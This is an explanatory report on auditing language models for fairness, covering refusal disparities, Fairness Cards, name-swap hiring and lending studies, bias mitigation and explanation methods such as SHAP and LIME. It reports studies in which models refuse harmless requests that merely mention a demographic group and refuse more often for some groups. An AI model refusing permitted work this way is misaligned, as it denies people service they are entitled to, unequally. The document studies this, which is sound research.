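| Stereotype rate, refusals counted as clean | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| Refusal rate | 2% | 12% |

If the team drops the refusals, the groups look equal. If it counts each refusal as an answer without stereotypes, as Amazon's Bedrock judge does, group B looks better off, although its couples are six times as likely to get no speech. The unequal access shows up only if the team reports refusals separately.

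The main evidence that refusals vary by group comes from *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025). Khorramrouz and Levy inserted each of 41 groups into 800 templates that request harmful text about a group, such as a blog post arguing that its members don't deserve healthcare. They sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, using two safety settings for Gemini. They sorted the responses into compliance, partial refusal (the model writes the text but adds a disclaimer) and full refusal.

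The mix of responses differed significantly between groups for 15 of the 16 combinations of model setup and attribute tested. The exception was gender in GPT-4o. Mexicans had the highest refusal rate of any nationality overall, and Jews and Muslims had the highest of any religion. Americans, Canadians, French people and Taoists were among the groups with the lowest rates.

With thousands of responses in each test, even a small difference can be statistically significant. The paper shows refusal rates only in charts, but its test statistics allow a rough calculation of Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no link between group and response) to 1 (a perfect link). For the 15 significant results, it ranges from about 0.10 to 0.33, a weak to moderate link. Many requests got the same treatment whatever the group. For example, GPT-4o refused 430 of the 800 templates for all 21 nationalities. The automatic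 labelling was also much better at identifying full refusals than at telling compliance from partial refusal, where its labels often differed from people's.

All of these requests were harmful, so a high refusal rate protects the targeted group. The models refused requests to insult Mexicans more often than requests to insult French people, which is unfair to French people, but nobody was denied a useful service. Testing for unequal access requires harmless requests.

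*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that naming a demographic group can be enough to make a model refuse a harmless prompt. It also explains why raw refusal rates can mislead. If a benchmark mentions Muslims mostly in toxic prompts, a model that refuses all toxic prompts and no others will seem biased against Muslims. After adjusting for this, the study found gaps in refusal rates between groups of at most 1.16 percentage points in Llama 3 8B and 2.16 in Teuken, another open model. Even gaps this small would lead a chatbot with millions of users to turn away many people.

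In the Qwen experiment, refusals made no difference. The program flagged two of the 3,200 outputs as refusals, both of them stories. It counts any text containing the word "sorry" as a refusal, so the two stories may just contain a character apologising.

### Fairness Cards

Readers can't tell why two audits of the same model disagree unless both auditors describe their tests. Vladimirova and colleagues propose a standard document for this, the Fairness Card. It builds on the model card, a format from 2019 that describes a trained model and encourages developers to report its performance for different groups. A Fairness Card describes the test as well as the model. Its authors list eight required parts:

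1. the model version, and how the product differs from the underlying model
2. the intended use
3. the harms the test covers
4. the groups and combinations of groups
5. the prompts, sampling settings, seeds and treatment of refusals
6. the metrics, scorers and thresholds
7. any measures taken to reduce bias, and their costs
8. the plan for monitoring after release

The fifth part adds the most to a model card. A researcher auditing a fixed set of model weights can fill in a shorter version, but a company has to describe the whole product, including its hidden instructions and safety filters, because these can change who gets an answer. A company that can't release its data still has to disclose how it ran the test.

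The card for the Qwen experiment states its decision rule, which is to raise an alarm if any group exceeds 5% in any prompt family. This lets readers work out how often the rule would raise false alarms. With four groups and four families, the rule checks 16 cells. Even with 200 independent outputs per cell, a model with a true rate of 3% in every cell would trigger it about half of the time by chance, and adding families would make false alarms more likely.

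Vladimirova and colleagues acknowledge the cards' limits. A company could choose prompts that make its model look good, describe them accurately and still mislead people. For example, it could test Qwen only on HR memos, though a critic with the card could see that stories were missing. The cards also don't determine which groups or harms matter, and they don't directly measure unfair decisions about jobs or loans. If a company keeps changing its model or filters, outsiders can't repeat the test, however well the card describes it.

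Another objection is that developers would fill in the card as a formality and then cite it as proof of fairness. The proposal's answer is that a card records assumptions and doesn't certify anything. That is true of the design, but the paper includes only two completed cards, one for an imaginary chatbot, and doesn't test whether cards change what developers do. The older toolkits also lacked evidence of such an effect.

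### What the AI companies report

AI companies publish long safety reports, called system cards, with new models. Anthropic's June 2026 card lists three tests under bias and integrity: political even-handedness, BBQ and election integrity. Anthropic published a newer card in September, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, so the June list may be out of date.

OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.5 (April 2026) and GPT-5.6 (July 2026) each list one bias test, the first-person fairness test, which changes the user's name. Both cards place it just before the section on preparedness for severe risks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has no bias section at that point. The sections before that point cover harmful requests, hacking, health, factual errors, alignment and monitoring. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than earlier models, but doesn't break that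 result down by the group a request mentions.

Vladimirova and colleagues looked at reports from several companies. Google's Gemini 3 Pro model card emphasized safety and review processes. Mistral published results for its Mixtral model on BBQ, a bias benchmark, while DeepSeek's report on its third model contained little or no discussion of bias.

Nobody can rank the companies' models by fairness from these cards. A model could do well on OpenAI's test, which concerns fairness to the user, and badly on BBQ, which concerns stereotypes about other people, or the reverse. Even two BBQ scores are comparable only if both companies used the same prompt format, given how much small changes affected GLM 4.7 Flash. OpenAI also warns in the Astra card that readers should generally not compare its safety scores with those in earlier cards, because the policies, graders and datasets change.

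A better comparison requires one team to run the same test on every model. Anthropic did this for politics, using an automated test of whether a model treats opposing views with equal depth, engagement and quality (*Measuring political bias in Claude*, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. These models are now old, and the test measures the treatment of political views, not of groups such as women or Muslims.

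The scores also depend on the grader, which was itself a Claude model. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check where GPT-5 graded a sample of 250 prompts. The two graders differed most on Llama 4, the model with the lowest score. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. So Llama 4's low score may depend partly on whether an evasive answer counts as unequal treatment, much as the wedding-speech results depend on how the team counts refusals.

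OpenAI's test of political bias used 500 prompts and based its measures on the company's own rules for how ChatGPT should behave, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*. Its results for GPT-5 therefore can't confirm or refute the 89% from Anthropic's test.

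## Where fairness tools still work

An employer can use the same language model to write a reference letter or to read a résumé and answer yes or no. Screening résumés this way provides most of what the older toolkits need, because every applicant gets a decision, the employer knows who applied, and it may later find out who did well in the job. Whether a group fairness metric makes sense therefore depends more on the task than on the type of model.

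In *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025) ran language models on the kind of tabular data the toolkits were built for. They took tables such as the old US census dataset, turned each row into lines of plain English ("Age: 39", "Hours worked per week: 40") and asked the models whether the person earned more than $50,000. The answers go in the Ŷ column, where a tabular model's predictions would go.

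Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, removed free text from simulated mortgage decisions by blocking every token except "A" for approve and "B" for deny. This turned the model into a two-class classifier, and the difference between the two tokens' scores measures its confidence.

### Audits that swap the name

In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose software screens job applicants, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) opens with this case and then tests language models the way economists have long tested employers. The researchers wrote pairs of candidate profiles for about 6,000 real US job adverts. The profiles in each pair were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically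 white name. The researchers asked 14 models for a one-word decision on whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview, and each model judged 24,024 pairs.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, invited only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. In the other 94% of pairs it treated both the same. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points, which is larger than the 1.6 points in a recent field experiment with human employers. McNemar's test, the usual one for paired yes-or-no answers, uses only the pairs in which the answers differ:

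(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186

Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so chance can't explain this gap.

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results are not significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four, including GPT-5.4 mini, showed no clear gap. Most of the later models also favoured women, Claude 3 Haiku by as much as 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations, but only one of their models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, predates 2024.

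Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found even less difference between groups. They tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests for a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision, or a ranking of four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, the models shortlisted 56% of candidates overall, and the rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points.

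When four candidates had the same résumé under different names, the models ranked them equal every time, and when asked what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. The ranking results therefore come from sets of candidates with different qualifications, for which the models gave this answer only 2% of the time. The study still has only 12 underlying profiles for each kind of decision, and names are a weak cue, as the experiments with dialect and chat histories showed.

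Being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 places in the ranking, an effect about as large as that of any name. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found a similar order effect when models compared two résumés side by side. The study tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs and found little or no bias for names associated with race, ethnicity or Indian castes. The format of the answer made more difference, and numerical scores generally separated stronger candidates from weaker ones better than pass-or-fail answers did.

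A language model that ranks a list of applicants may favour the first name, which a tabular model that scores one applicant at a time can't do. An employer using a language model this way should shuffle the list and repeat the ranking, and run its fairness test in the format the product uses.

In lending, the results of fairness tests depend partly on how the prompt conveys race. Tripathy and Buckmann gave Google's Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications, with each pair differing only in a racially associated name, and found no racial gap in approvals. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) reports a test in which the prompt stated the applicant's race and asked for an interest rate. With a short prompt, three models gave rates that differed by race by at least 13.1 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), the size of a gap in an earlier study of mortgages. The two results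 are compatible because the second test used a stronger racial cue and a finer-grained outcome. The name test is closer to real use, though, since a lender has little reason to state an applicant's race in the prompt.

*MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that some lenders have begun using language models to help their loan officers. On its benchmark of loan-origination questions, the best closed model had an F1 of 80.8%, and models were systematically biased in whom they perceived as foreign, a bias linked to non-English names. A lender would therefore have reason to worry about accuracy as well as fairness.

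### Why a model can pass one test and fail another

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) used roughly 10,000 pairs of a real applicant and a job, each with the applicant's self-reported sex or race and a label for whether they got an on-site interview, an offer or the job. This is almost exactly the table that Aequitas or Fairlearn takes as input. The researchers removed names and other personal details, had nine language models score each résumé against the job, and counted an applicant as selected if the score was at or above that model's median.

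| Share selected | Match Score | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 64.3% | 76.6% | 66.2% |
| Black | 66.3% | 65.9% | 53.7% |
| Hispanic | 66.9% | 71.7% | 46.7% |
| Native American | 66.9% | 59.3% | 46.2% |
| White | 66.4% | 68.5% | 56.9% |
| Lowest rate divided by highest, all seven groups | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

Eight of the nine language models failed the 80% rule for race, and all nine failed it for combinations of race and sex. Match Score, a specialised model trained on hiring data, passed easily. However, it is made by Eightfold, the hiring-software company that employs all the researchers, so they had an obvious interest in this result. The language models are also old now, and GPT-4o's ratio has a margin of error of 0.07, so its true value could be above 0.8.

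These gaps are compatible with the name tests, which give two people the same résumé and check whether the model reacts to the name. Here the model never saw a name, but the résumés differed. A model can ignore names and still reject one group more often because that group's members have less of the experience it scores highly. That experience may be necessary for the job, or the model may be undervaluing some schools and employers.

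The labels could help tell these explanations apart. If the model also selected a smaller share of the *successful* Native American candidates, differences in qualifications would be a less convincing explanation. The ratios in the table don't use the labels. But the labels record whom employers chose, so they may be biased in the same way as the managers' reviews. An employer should test both with and without the labels, and can use the toolkits' selection-rate metrics unchanged.

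### Reducing a gap in a rented model

Measuring a gap requires only the model's decisions, but most methods for reducing one require much more.

Reweighting the training data is the method from the London police project. In AIF360's version, an example from group a with label y gets the weight

P(A = a) · P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y)

Suppose the training data has 50 people from each of two groups, and 30 people in the first group and 10 in the second are labeled qualified. A qualified person from the second group gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.1 = 2, and one from the first group gets 0.67. After weighting, the qualified people in each group count as 20, so the model no longer learns that members of the first group are more often qualified. If both groups have the same share of qualified people, as in the invented hiring firm, every weight is 1 and the method has no effect.

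A constraint during training works on the model's objective instead. One method, MinDiff, adds a penalty to the usual measure of error:

total loss = prediction error + λ × distance between the groups' score distributions

A larger λ makes the groups' scores more alike but usually lowers accuracy somewhat. Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer adjusts decisions without changing the trained model.

| Method | What a team needs |
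|---|---|
| Reweighting | The training data, with labels and groups, and the ability to retrain the model |
| Constraint during training | The same, plus control over the training objective |
| Adjusting decisions | The model's scores, and a sample of cases with known groups and usually labels |

A company that rents a closed model such as GPT or Claude can't use the first two on the model itself, because it doesn't have the training data or the weights. It gets only generated tokens and, at best, the probabilities of some of them. If the provider sells fine-tuning (extra training on the customer's examples), the company can reweight those examples, but not the text the model originally learned from. A company that runs an open-weight model has more freedom, although training a large one is expensive.

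A team can also put the goal in the prompt, for instance by telling the model to assign labels equally across groups. Xian and colleagues describe the results of such instructions as inconsistent, and when an instruction fails, the team has few ways to fix it other than trial and error.

### A small fair classifier on top of a large model

Xian and colleagues propose working around the lack of access by leaving the language model unchanged and training a small classifier on its answers. For the census data, with sex as the protected attribute, the method has three steps.

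1. Write questions about both the label and the group. One asks whether the person earns more than $50,000. Two more ask for the person's sex, first on the assumption that the income is above $50,000 and then on the assumption that it isn't. The data given to the model leaves out sex and race.

2. Put the questions to the model and record the probability of each answer. Suppose it gives a 60% chance of a high income, a 30% chance that the person is a woman if the income is high, and a 50% chance if it is low. Multiplication gives four numbers: 0.18 for a high-earning woman, 0.42 for a high-earning man, and 0.20 each for a low-earning woman and man.

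3. Correct these numbers against people whose income and sex are known, then train a small classifier on them with an ordinary fairness algorithm.

In theory, the best fair classifier depends only on the probability, for each person, of each label and of each combination of group and label. If the language model estimated these perfectly, nothing else in the person's record would help. For demographic parity, this classifier amounts to a cut-off that shifts with the person's probable group, whereas ThresholdOptimizer requires each person's actual group when it makes the decision.

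One of the three algorithms in the experiments adds a fairness constraint during training, and Xian and colleagues ran it directly from AIF360. The company can't apply such a constraint when GPT-4o is trained, but it can when it trains its own small classifier on top of GPT-4o.

The experiments covered five datasets and four language models, including GPT-4o. Adding the fair algorithms generally improved the models' balance of accuracy and fairness. For the open-weight models, the method also beat classifiers trained on the model's internal representations. Those representations have thousands of dimensions and are easy to overfit with little data, while the census task needs only four numbers per person.

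The method does less well against ordinary tabular models. According to the paper's abstract, it outperforms fair classifiers trained on the original columns, but the detailed results show this only in some cases. On the census data, it did better with fewer than about 1,000 training examples. With more examples, its performance levelled off and the tabular classifier overtook it. Tripathy and Buckmann likewise note that language models usually predict credit risk from structured data less well than established methods do. A bank with good tabular data and enough past loans should probably keep its tabular model and use a language model for documents that don't fit into columns.

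The bigger obstacle is the need for labelled data. In the main experiments, the training sets had between 2,000 and 20,000 examples, each with a correct answer and a known group, and the researchers used thousands more for validation. Companies often choose a language model because they lack this kind of data.

The method also requires the model to guess people's sex or race, which many employers would be reluctant to do even to make their decisions fairer. Leaving out this guess made the results worse in nearly all cases. But it made no difference on a criminal-justice dataset, apparently because the model guessed race badly, or in predicting occupations from short biographies, where the model's probabilities for 28 occupations already contained much of the information about sex.

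### Open-ended text with one known use

Many companies use a language model for a single purpose, such as summarising patients' notes or drafting replies to complaints. Such text has no correct answer, but the company knows which prompts to test. *Bring Your Own Prompts* (Bouchard, 2024) builds a framework around testing those prompts, and the free Python package LangFair implements it. The package's maintainers work at CVS Health, an American health-care company.

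The framework defines a use case as a model plus a population of prompts that a team can sample. To get a short list of metrics, the team identifies whether the task is text generation, classification or recommendation, whether the prompts mention protected attributes, and what the people responsible consider fair, such as equal selection rates or equal error rates.

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) say in *LangFair* that traditional fairness metrics still apply to classification as long as the team can link each input to a group. LangFair takes its classification metrics from the older toolkits and computes them as differences, like AIF360, or ratios, like Aequitas. It also uses Aequitas's rule for choosing whether to measure false positives or false negatives.

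Suppose an employer uses a model to summarise each résumé for its recruiters. Because the task is text generation, LangFair measures toxicity and stereotypes. Some prompts also mention gender, because the résumés contain words like "she" or "women's", and the employer wants men and women with the same career to get the same summary, so LangFair adds counterfactual metrics. It swaps the gendered words, generates summaries of both versions and compares them. Bouchard recommends about 1,000 prompts with 25 responses each.

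One of these metrics, counterfactual ROUGE-L, measures how many words two texts share in the same order. It divides the length of the longest shared sequence by the length of each text, then takes the harmonic mean of the two results. If the man's summary says "Led a sales team of ten" and the woman's says "Supported a sales team of ten", five of the six words match and the score is about 0.83 out of 1, but a recruiter would care most about the word that differs. The sentiment metric might miss it too, since neither sentence is negative. LangFair picks relevant prompts, but its general-purpose scorers have the same weaknesses as any others, so an employer worried about how summaries describe leadership needs a scorer that measures it.

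The check for protected attributes also has a gap because it searches only for listed words. A résumé headed "Lakisha" with no gendered or racial terms could pass unless the team adds names to the list. Bouchard treats prompts without such terms as much less risky, but deleting protected columns failed in tabular models, which is a reason for caution.

Bouchard's experiments support testing on one's own prompts. Across five models and five sets of prompts, fairness results varied far more between prompt sets than between models. In an earlier version of the paper, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of toxic sentences was about 73 times higher with a set of prompts chosen to provoke toxic text than with another set. A large difference was predictable, but it still shows how little a generic benchmark can reveal about a tool that summarises résumés.

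There is less evidence that people use the package. Its designers intended it for real systems that need governance audits, but their paper doesn't give user numbers. Bouchard describes the examples as hypothetical and unrelated to CVS Health's work, so they can't show whether the company tests its own products this way. Bouchard also acknowledges that the framework doesn't suit general chatbots, whose users may type anything.

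### What providers and deployers can each do

A company that builds a résumé summariser knows the tool's prompts, unlike the company that trained the model. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* proposes dividing fairness work between the two kinds of company, with different duties for each.

| | Provider, which supplies the model | Deployer, which builds a product on it |
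|---|---|---|
| Disclose | Which companies use the model, and in what fields | Users' groups, how the product personalises answers, and what people use it for |
| Investigate | How decisions in training affect bias in later products | How the product performs before and after release, on real and artificial data, with inside and outside testers |

The proposal would still require providers to fix blatant problems, such as training data in which every picture of a group is offensive. But it rejects a general duty to "debias" a model, because the same behaviour can be harmful in one product and useful in another. For example, a model that can't produce racist language may be no help to someone searching old property deeds for clauses that barred Black buyers.

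A list of a model's customers would show where its bias could hurt the same person repeatedly. If ten employers screen applicants with the same model, all ten may reject an applicant it scores too low. The deployer's data on which groups its users belong to is more sensitive, because a leak could put people such as non-citizens at risk. The proposal would restrict access to this data and let companies share it only with auditors and public agencies.

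The proposal avoids fixed targets, such as a selection-rate ratio of 0.8, because nobody can set a sensible target without knowing how the model will be used. That argument is good when applied to a general-purpose model, but much weaker for a finished hiring product, such as a résumé screener, because its use is known. A regulator can ask the company selling it for selection rates as well as a description of the tests. Disclosure alone may change little, and the proposal concedes that transparency doesn't guarantee accountability.

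### A fair summary and an unfair decision

Even a good test of the summariser covers only part of the hiring process, which also includes a recruiter. The example of the two screening models showed that a process can be unfair even when each of its parts is fair.

Human review is an unreliable safeguard. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment in which biased recommendations from a language model changed the decisions of people reviewing résumés. New York City's law on automated hiring tools exempted systems with human oversight, although research suggests that such oversight often fails to prevent bias, according to *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*.

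A summary can also cause unfairness without being biased itself. If it leaves out the same details for everyone, recruiters may fill the gaps with their own assumptions about men and women.

The employer can check for this by randomly giving recruiters either full résumés or summaries and comparing how often they invite men and women. Suppose they invite 40% of men and 40% of women with full résumés, but 40% of men and 34% of women with summaries. Using the summaries has created a gap of six percentage points, even though they might have passed every LangFair test. Fairlearn can compute this gap without a scorer because an invitation is a yes-or-no decision about a known person.

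Such an experiment needs many applicants. With 1,000 applications in each of the four combinations of sex and format, the margin of error on the extra gap is about six points, so the employer would only just detect it. Most employers would have to pool their results with others that use the same product, which would be easier if the supplier disclosed who they were.

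## Explaining generated text with SHAP and LIME

An employer that finds its résumé summariser treats men and women differently will want to know what in the input caused the difference. For a tabular model, LIME and SHAP can help answer that question by changing the input, rerunning the model and measuring how much its score changes. But a summariser takes a document instead of a row of columns and returns text instead of a score, so neither tool can explain a summary without being adapted.

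LIME fits a simple formula to the scores of the altered inputs. For a prompt with three sentences, the formula might be

score ≈ 0.1 + 0.6 × (sentence 1 present) + 0.2 × (sentence 2 present) + 0 × (sentence 3 present)

LIME might explain a generated text by showing that the first sentence of the input mattered most and the third didn't matter. Its formula only adds up the separate effects of the sentences, so it fits badly when two sentences matter only in combination. Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, take combinations into account.

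### Shapley values with two sentences

Lloyd Shapley published his formula in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. In an explanation, the players are the parts of the input and the winnings are the model's score. The share of part i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

n is the number of parts, and the sum runs over every set S of parts other than i, including the empty set. |S| is the number of parts in S, and v(S) is the model's score when the input contains only those parts. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the probability that exactly the parts in S come before part i when all the parts are put in random order. The second bracket is how much the score changes when part i is added to S.

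Suppose a prompt for a reference letter contains two facts, that Emily runs the robotics club and that the club won a national prize. The score is 1 if the letter says that Emily led a prize-winning team and 0 otherwise, and the model writes this only when the prompt contains both facts. If the facts are added one at a time, the score stays at 0 after the first and rises to 1 after the second. Each fact is equally likely to come second, so each gets a share of 1/2.

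A simpler method, leave-one-out, removes one part at a time from the full prompt. Removing either fact lowers the score from 1 to 0, so leave-one-out credits each fact with 1, a total of 2 for a score of 1. It gives too little credit when parts of the prompt repeat the same information. If both sentences say that Emily led the winning team, removing either one leaves the score at 1, so both get zero. Shapley's formula again gives each 1/2.

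The Shapley formula guarantees several properties. The shares add up to the difference between the score for the full input and the score for an empty one (efficiency). Two parts with the same effect in every combination get the same share (symmetry). A part that never changes the score gets a share of zero (the null-player rule).

### What breaks when the output is text

The formula needs v(S) to be a number. To get one from a letter or a summary, a team needs a scalarizer, a function that turns generated text into one number. If the provider reveals the model's probabilities, the usual scalarizer measures how likely the model is to write its original answer after the change to the prompt. It averages the log probabilities of the ℓ tokens in that answer:

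score = (1/ℓ) × Σ log p(token t | earlier tokens, changed prompt)

For a one-token answer such as "approve", the score to explain is the log probability of that class, which LIME and SHAP already handle. If the provider returns only text, the team can generate a new answer from a changed prompt and score its similarity to the original answer.

The scalarizer determines what the explanation is about. If removing a sentence from the input changes "she led the team" to "she supported the team" in the output, most similarity scores will barely change, even though this may be the very change an employer worries about. To find out what made a letter less agentic, the team would have to use an agency classifier as the scalarizer, and the classifier's errors would affect the explanation just as they affect a fairness test.

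Unlike a table, a prompt also doesn't come divided into features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists possible features, from pieces of words to whole documents, system prompts and retrieved material, and notes that some methods require choosing them in advance. Tokens are the easiest units for software to use, but they work poorly for readers. If an explanation gives 4% of the credit to "rob" and 3% to "otics", readers learn little about why the letter mentions robotics.

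The number of subsets in the Shapley formula grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Ten sentences have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets, and each needs at least one answer from the language model. At three seconds per answer, generating them one after another takes about 51 minutes. Twenty sentences have more than a million subsets. A table with 20 columns has just as many, but a tabular model can score a million rows quickly and with little computation, whereas generating a million answers with a large language model is impractical for one explanation.

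### Which guarantees survive random outputs

Shapley's guarantees assume that v(S) is a fixed number. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines what happens when the model gives different answers to the same input.

Efficiency fails because the calculation uses the same subset's score more than once, and that score can change between runs. In the example of Emily's letter, the score with only the first fact counts in favour of that fact and against the other one. Suppose the score can now be anything from 0 to 1, and this subset scores 0.2 on one run and 0.4 on the next, while the other scores stay at 0, 0 and 1. The first fact gets ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 1 = 0.6, and the other gets ½ × 0 + ½ × (1 − 0.4) = 0.3. The shares add up to 0.9 instead of 1 because 0.2 and 0.4 don't cancel.

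Caching restores the guarantee. The software runs the model on each subset once, stores the score and reuses it wherever the formula needs it. With 0.2 in both places, the shares are 0.6 and 0.4. For ten sentences, caching also reduces the number of model calls from 10 × 1,024 = 10,240 to 1,024.

| Method | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null-player rule | Prompts to run for ten sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
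| Shapley, new answer every time | No | If observed | If observed | 10,240 |
| Shapley, cached | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1,024 |
| Sliding window of three sentences | No | No | Yes | At most 64, with caching |
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes | 11 |

Naudot and colleagues prove that a sentence gets zero credit if adding it never changes any measured score. When answers are random, the measured scores will almost always change a little, even for a sentence that has no effect on average, so the guarantee rarely applies. Caching makes the shares add up, but a share may still be mostly noise because the scores with and without the sentence come from separate random answers. Naudot and colleagues warn that caching can also make a model look less random than it is. A team can reduce the noise by averaging several answers for each subset before storing the score, but this again multiplies the number of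 answers the model must generate.

The sliding window is a compromise that keeps most of the prompt in place and calculates Shapley values for a few neighbouring sentences at a time. In one of the paper's examples, the shares of four parts should add up to 2, but the algorithm gives 1, 1, 3/4 and 1/2, which add up to 3.25. (The paper prints a total of 5/4, which doesn't follow from the algorithm.) The algorithm also gives two parts with identical roles different shares, 1 and 3/4.

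In the experiments, GPT-4.1 mini read a list of symptoms and named the most likely disease, with each symptom counted as one feature. The scalarizer compared each new answer with the answer to the full list. The experiments then measured how closely cached Shapley values, leave-one-out and a window of three symptoms matched the uncached Shapley values. As the number of symptoms changed, the match was most consistent for the cached version and fluctuated noticeably for leave-one-out, with the window in between. Between four and ten symptoms, running time grew exponentially for both Shapley versions and roughly linearly for leave-one-out and the window.

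The results suggest that a small window may be a reasonable trade-off. But the uncached values used as the standard also contain random noise, so matching them is weak evidence that an explanation is right.

### Starting with sentences

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) presents MExGen, a method that reduces the computation required. It first scores whole sentences, then splits only the most important ones into phrases or words and scores the input again.

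C-LIME, one version of MExGen, changes LIME in two ways. It sets the number of altered inputs in proportion to the number of units, for instance ten per unit, whereas ordinary LIME may run thousands however short the text is. It also removes only a few units at a time, so that the altered inputs stay close to the original. At ten altered inputs per unit, an article of 30 sentences takes 300 runs. If the user then splits three sentences into four phrases each, the resulting 39 units take another 390 runs. An exact Shapley calculation on the 30 sentences would take more than a billion. Another version, L-SHAP, approximates Shapley values using combinations of neighbouring units.

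To test the methods, the researchers removed the parts that each method ranked highest, up to 20% of the text, and measured how much the output changed. A higher score means the method found parts that mattered more. They compared MExGen with PartitionSHAP, the SHAP library's default method for text.

| Task and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out on the same units | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
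| One-sentence news summaries, DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| One-sentence news summaries, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| Longer news summaries, DistilBart | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| Longer news summaries, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Question answering, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

C-LIME and L-SHAP beat PartitionSHAP in every row, sometimes only slightly. With DistilBart, leave-one-out achieved most of the same improvement, which suggests that the improvement came more from using sentences and phrases as units than from the more complex algorithms. With Flan-UL2, leave-one-out did worse than PartitionSHAP, so the algorithm mattered more there. All three models are small or old by current standards, and larger ones may respond differently when part of a prompt is removed.

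The scalarizers ranked the parts of the input differently. The one that uses the model's own probabilities performed well whichever scalarizer the researchers used for the evaluation, so they recommend it when those probabilities are available. Of the scalarizers that don't need them, the similarity measure BERTScore produced the most similar rankings.

In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company, significantly more participants thought that the BERTScore scalarizer gave the more faithful explanation. They had no clear preference between sentence-level and finer explanations. Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that the survey measured how good the explanations seemed, not how good they were. A practitioner can tell whether the highlights in an article make sense, but not whether the model used the highlighted words.

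### Why IBM started a separate library

IBM put MExGen in ICX360 rather than in AIX360, its older explanation toolkit. ICX360 also includes two other methods, Token Highlighter and CELL. Token Highlighter estimates each token's importance from gradients, so it needs access to the model's internals. CELL looks for a small change to the prompt that changes the answer in a chosen way, much as the What-If Tool looks for a similar person with the opposite prediction.

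In one of CELL's examples, a user asks for the best way to get from New York to Los Angeles, and the model answers "Airline". When CELL changes "way" to "price", the answer becomes "$1,099". This explanation is less useful than the What-If Tool's because the new prompt is a different question, whereas a bank that changes an applicant's income in the tool is still deciding whether to approve a loan.

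Wei and colleagues compare ICX360 with SHAP and Captum, a library first built to explain PyTorch classifiers. Both older libraries now support language models.

| | SHAP | Captum | ICX360 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it work with text-only access? | Yes | No | Yes, except Token Highlighter |
| What gets a share of the credit? | Tokens or clusters of tokens | Tokens or units the user defines | Words, phrases, sentences or paragraphs |
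| What does it explain? | Each output token separately | The probability of the whole output | The whole output |
| Does it find contrasting prompts? | No | No | Yes |

SHAP treats a generated text as a series of classification problems, one for each token. If the text is a 40-token summary of an article, each part of the article gets 40 separate scores. A user can add these up, as Monteiro Paes and colleagues did for their comparison, but then each part has only one score for the entire summary.

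Wei and colleagues, who built ICX360, compare it with Captum, and one part of the comparison is unfair to Captum. Their table marks Captum as unable to explain a full output, but their text says that Captum uses the probability of the entire output. They have better evidence for C-LIME, their modified version of LIME. When C-LIME and Captum's standard LIME worked with the same sentences and phrases, and Captum could query the model at least as often, C-LIME found the more influential parts.

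ICX360 takes some of its basic software structure from AIX360, including the division between methods that need only a model's outputs and methods that need its internals. Most of the components IBM had to add handle text by dividing a prompt into units, replacing missing words, and turning answers into numbers. ICX360 also covers fewer kinds of explanation. All of its methods explain one answer at a time, whereas AIX360 could also help an executive judge whether a lending model was reasonable overall.

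### Do the explanations help people?

*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces FeatureSHAP for programmers who use language models to write or summarise code. FeatureSHAP divides a prompt into meaningful parts, such as the main task, a rule about capital letters and the required output. A 200-token prompt might have only eight such parts, which cuts the number of possible subsets from 2²⁰⁰ to 256.

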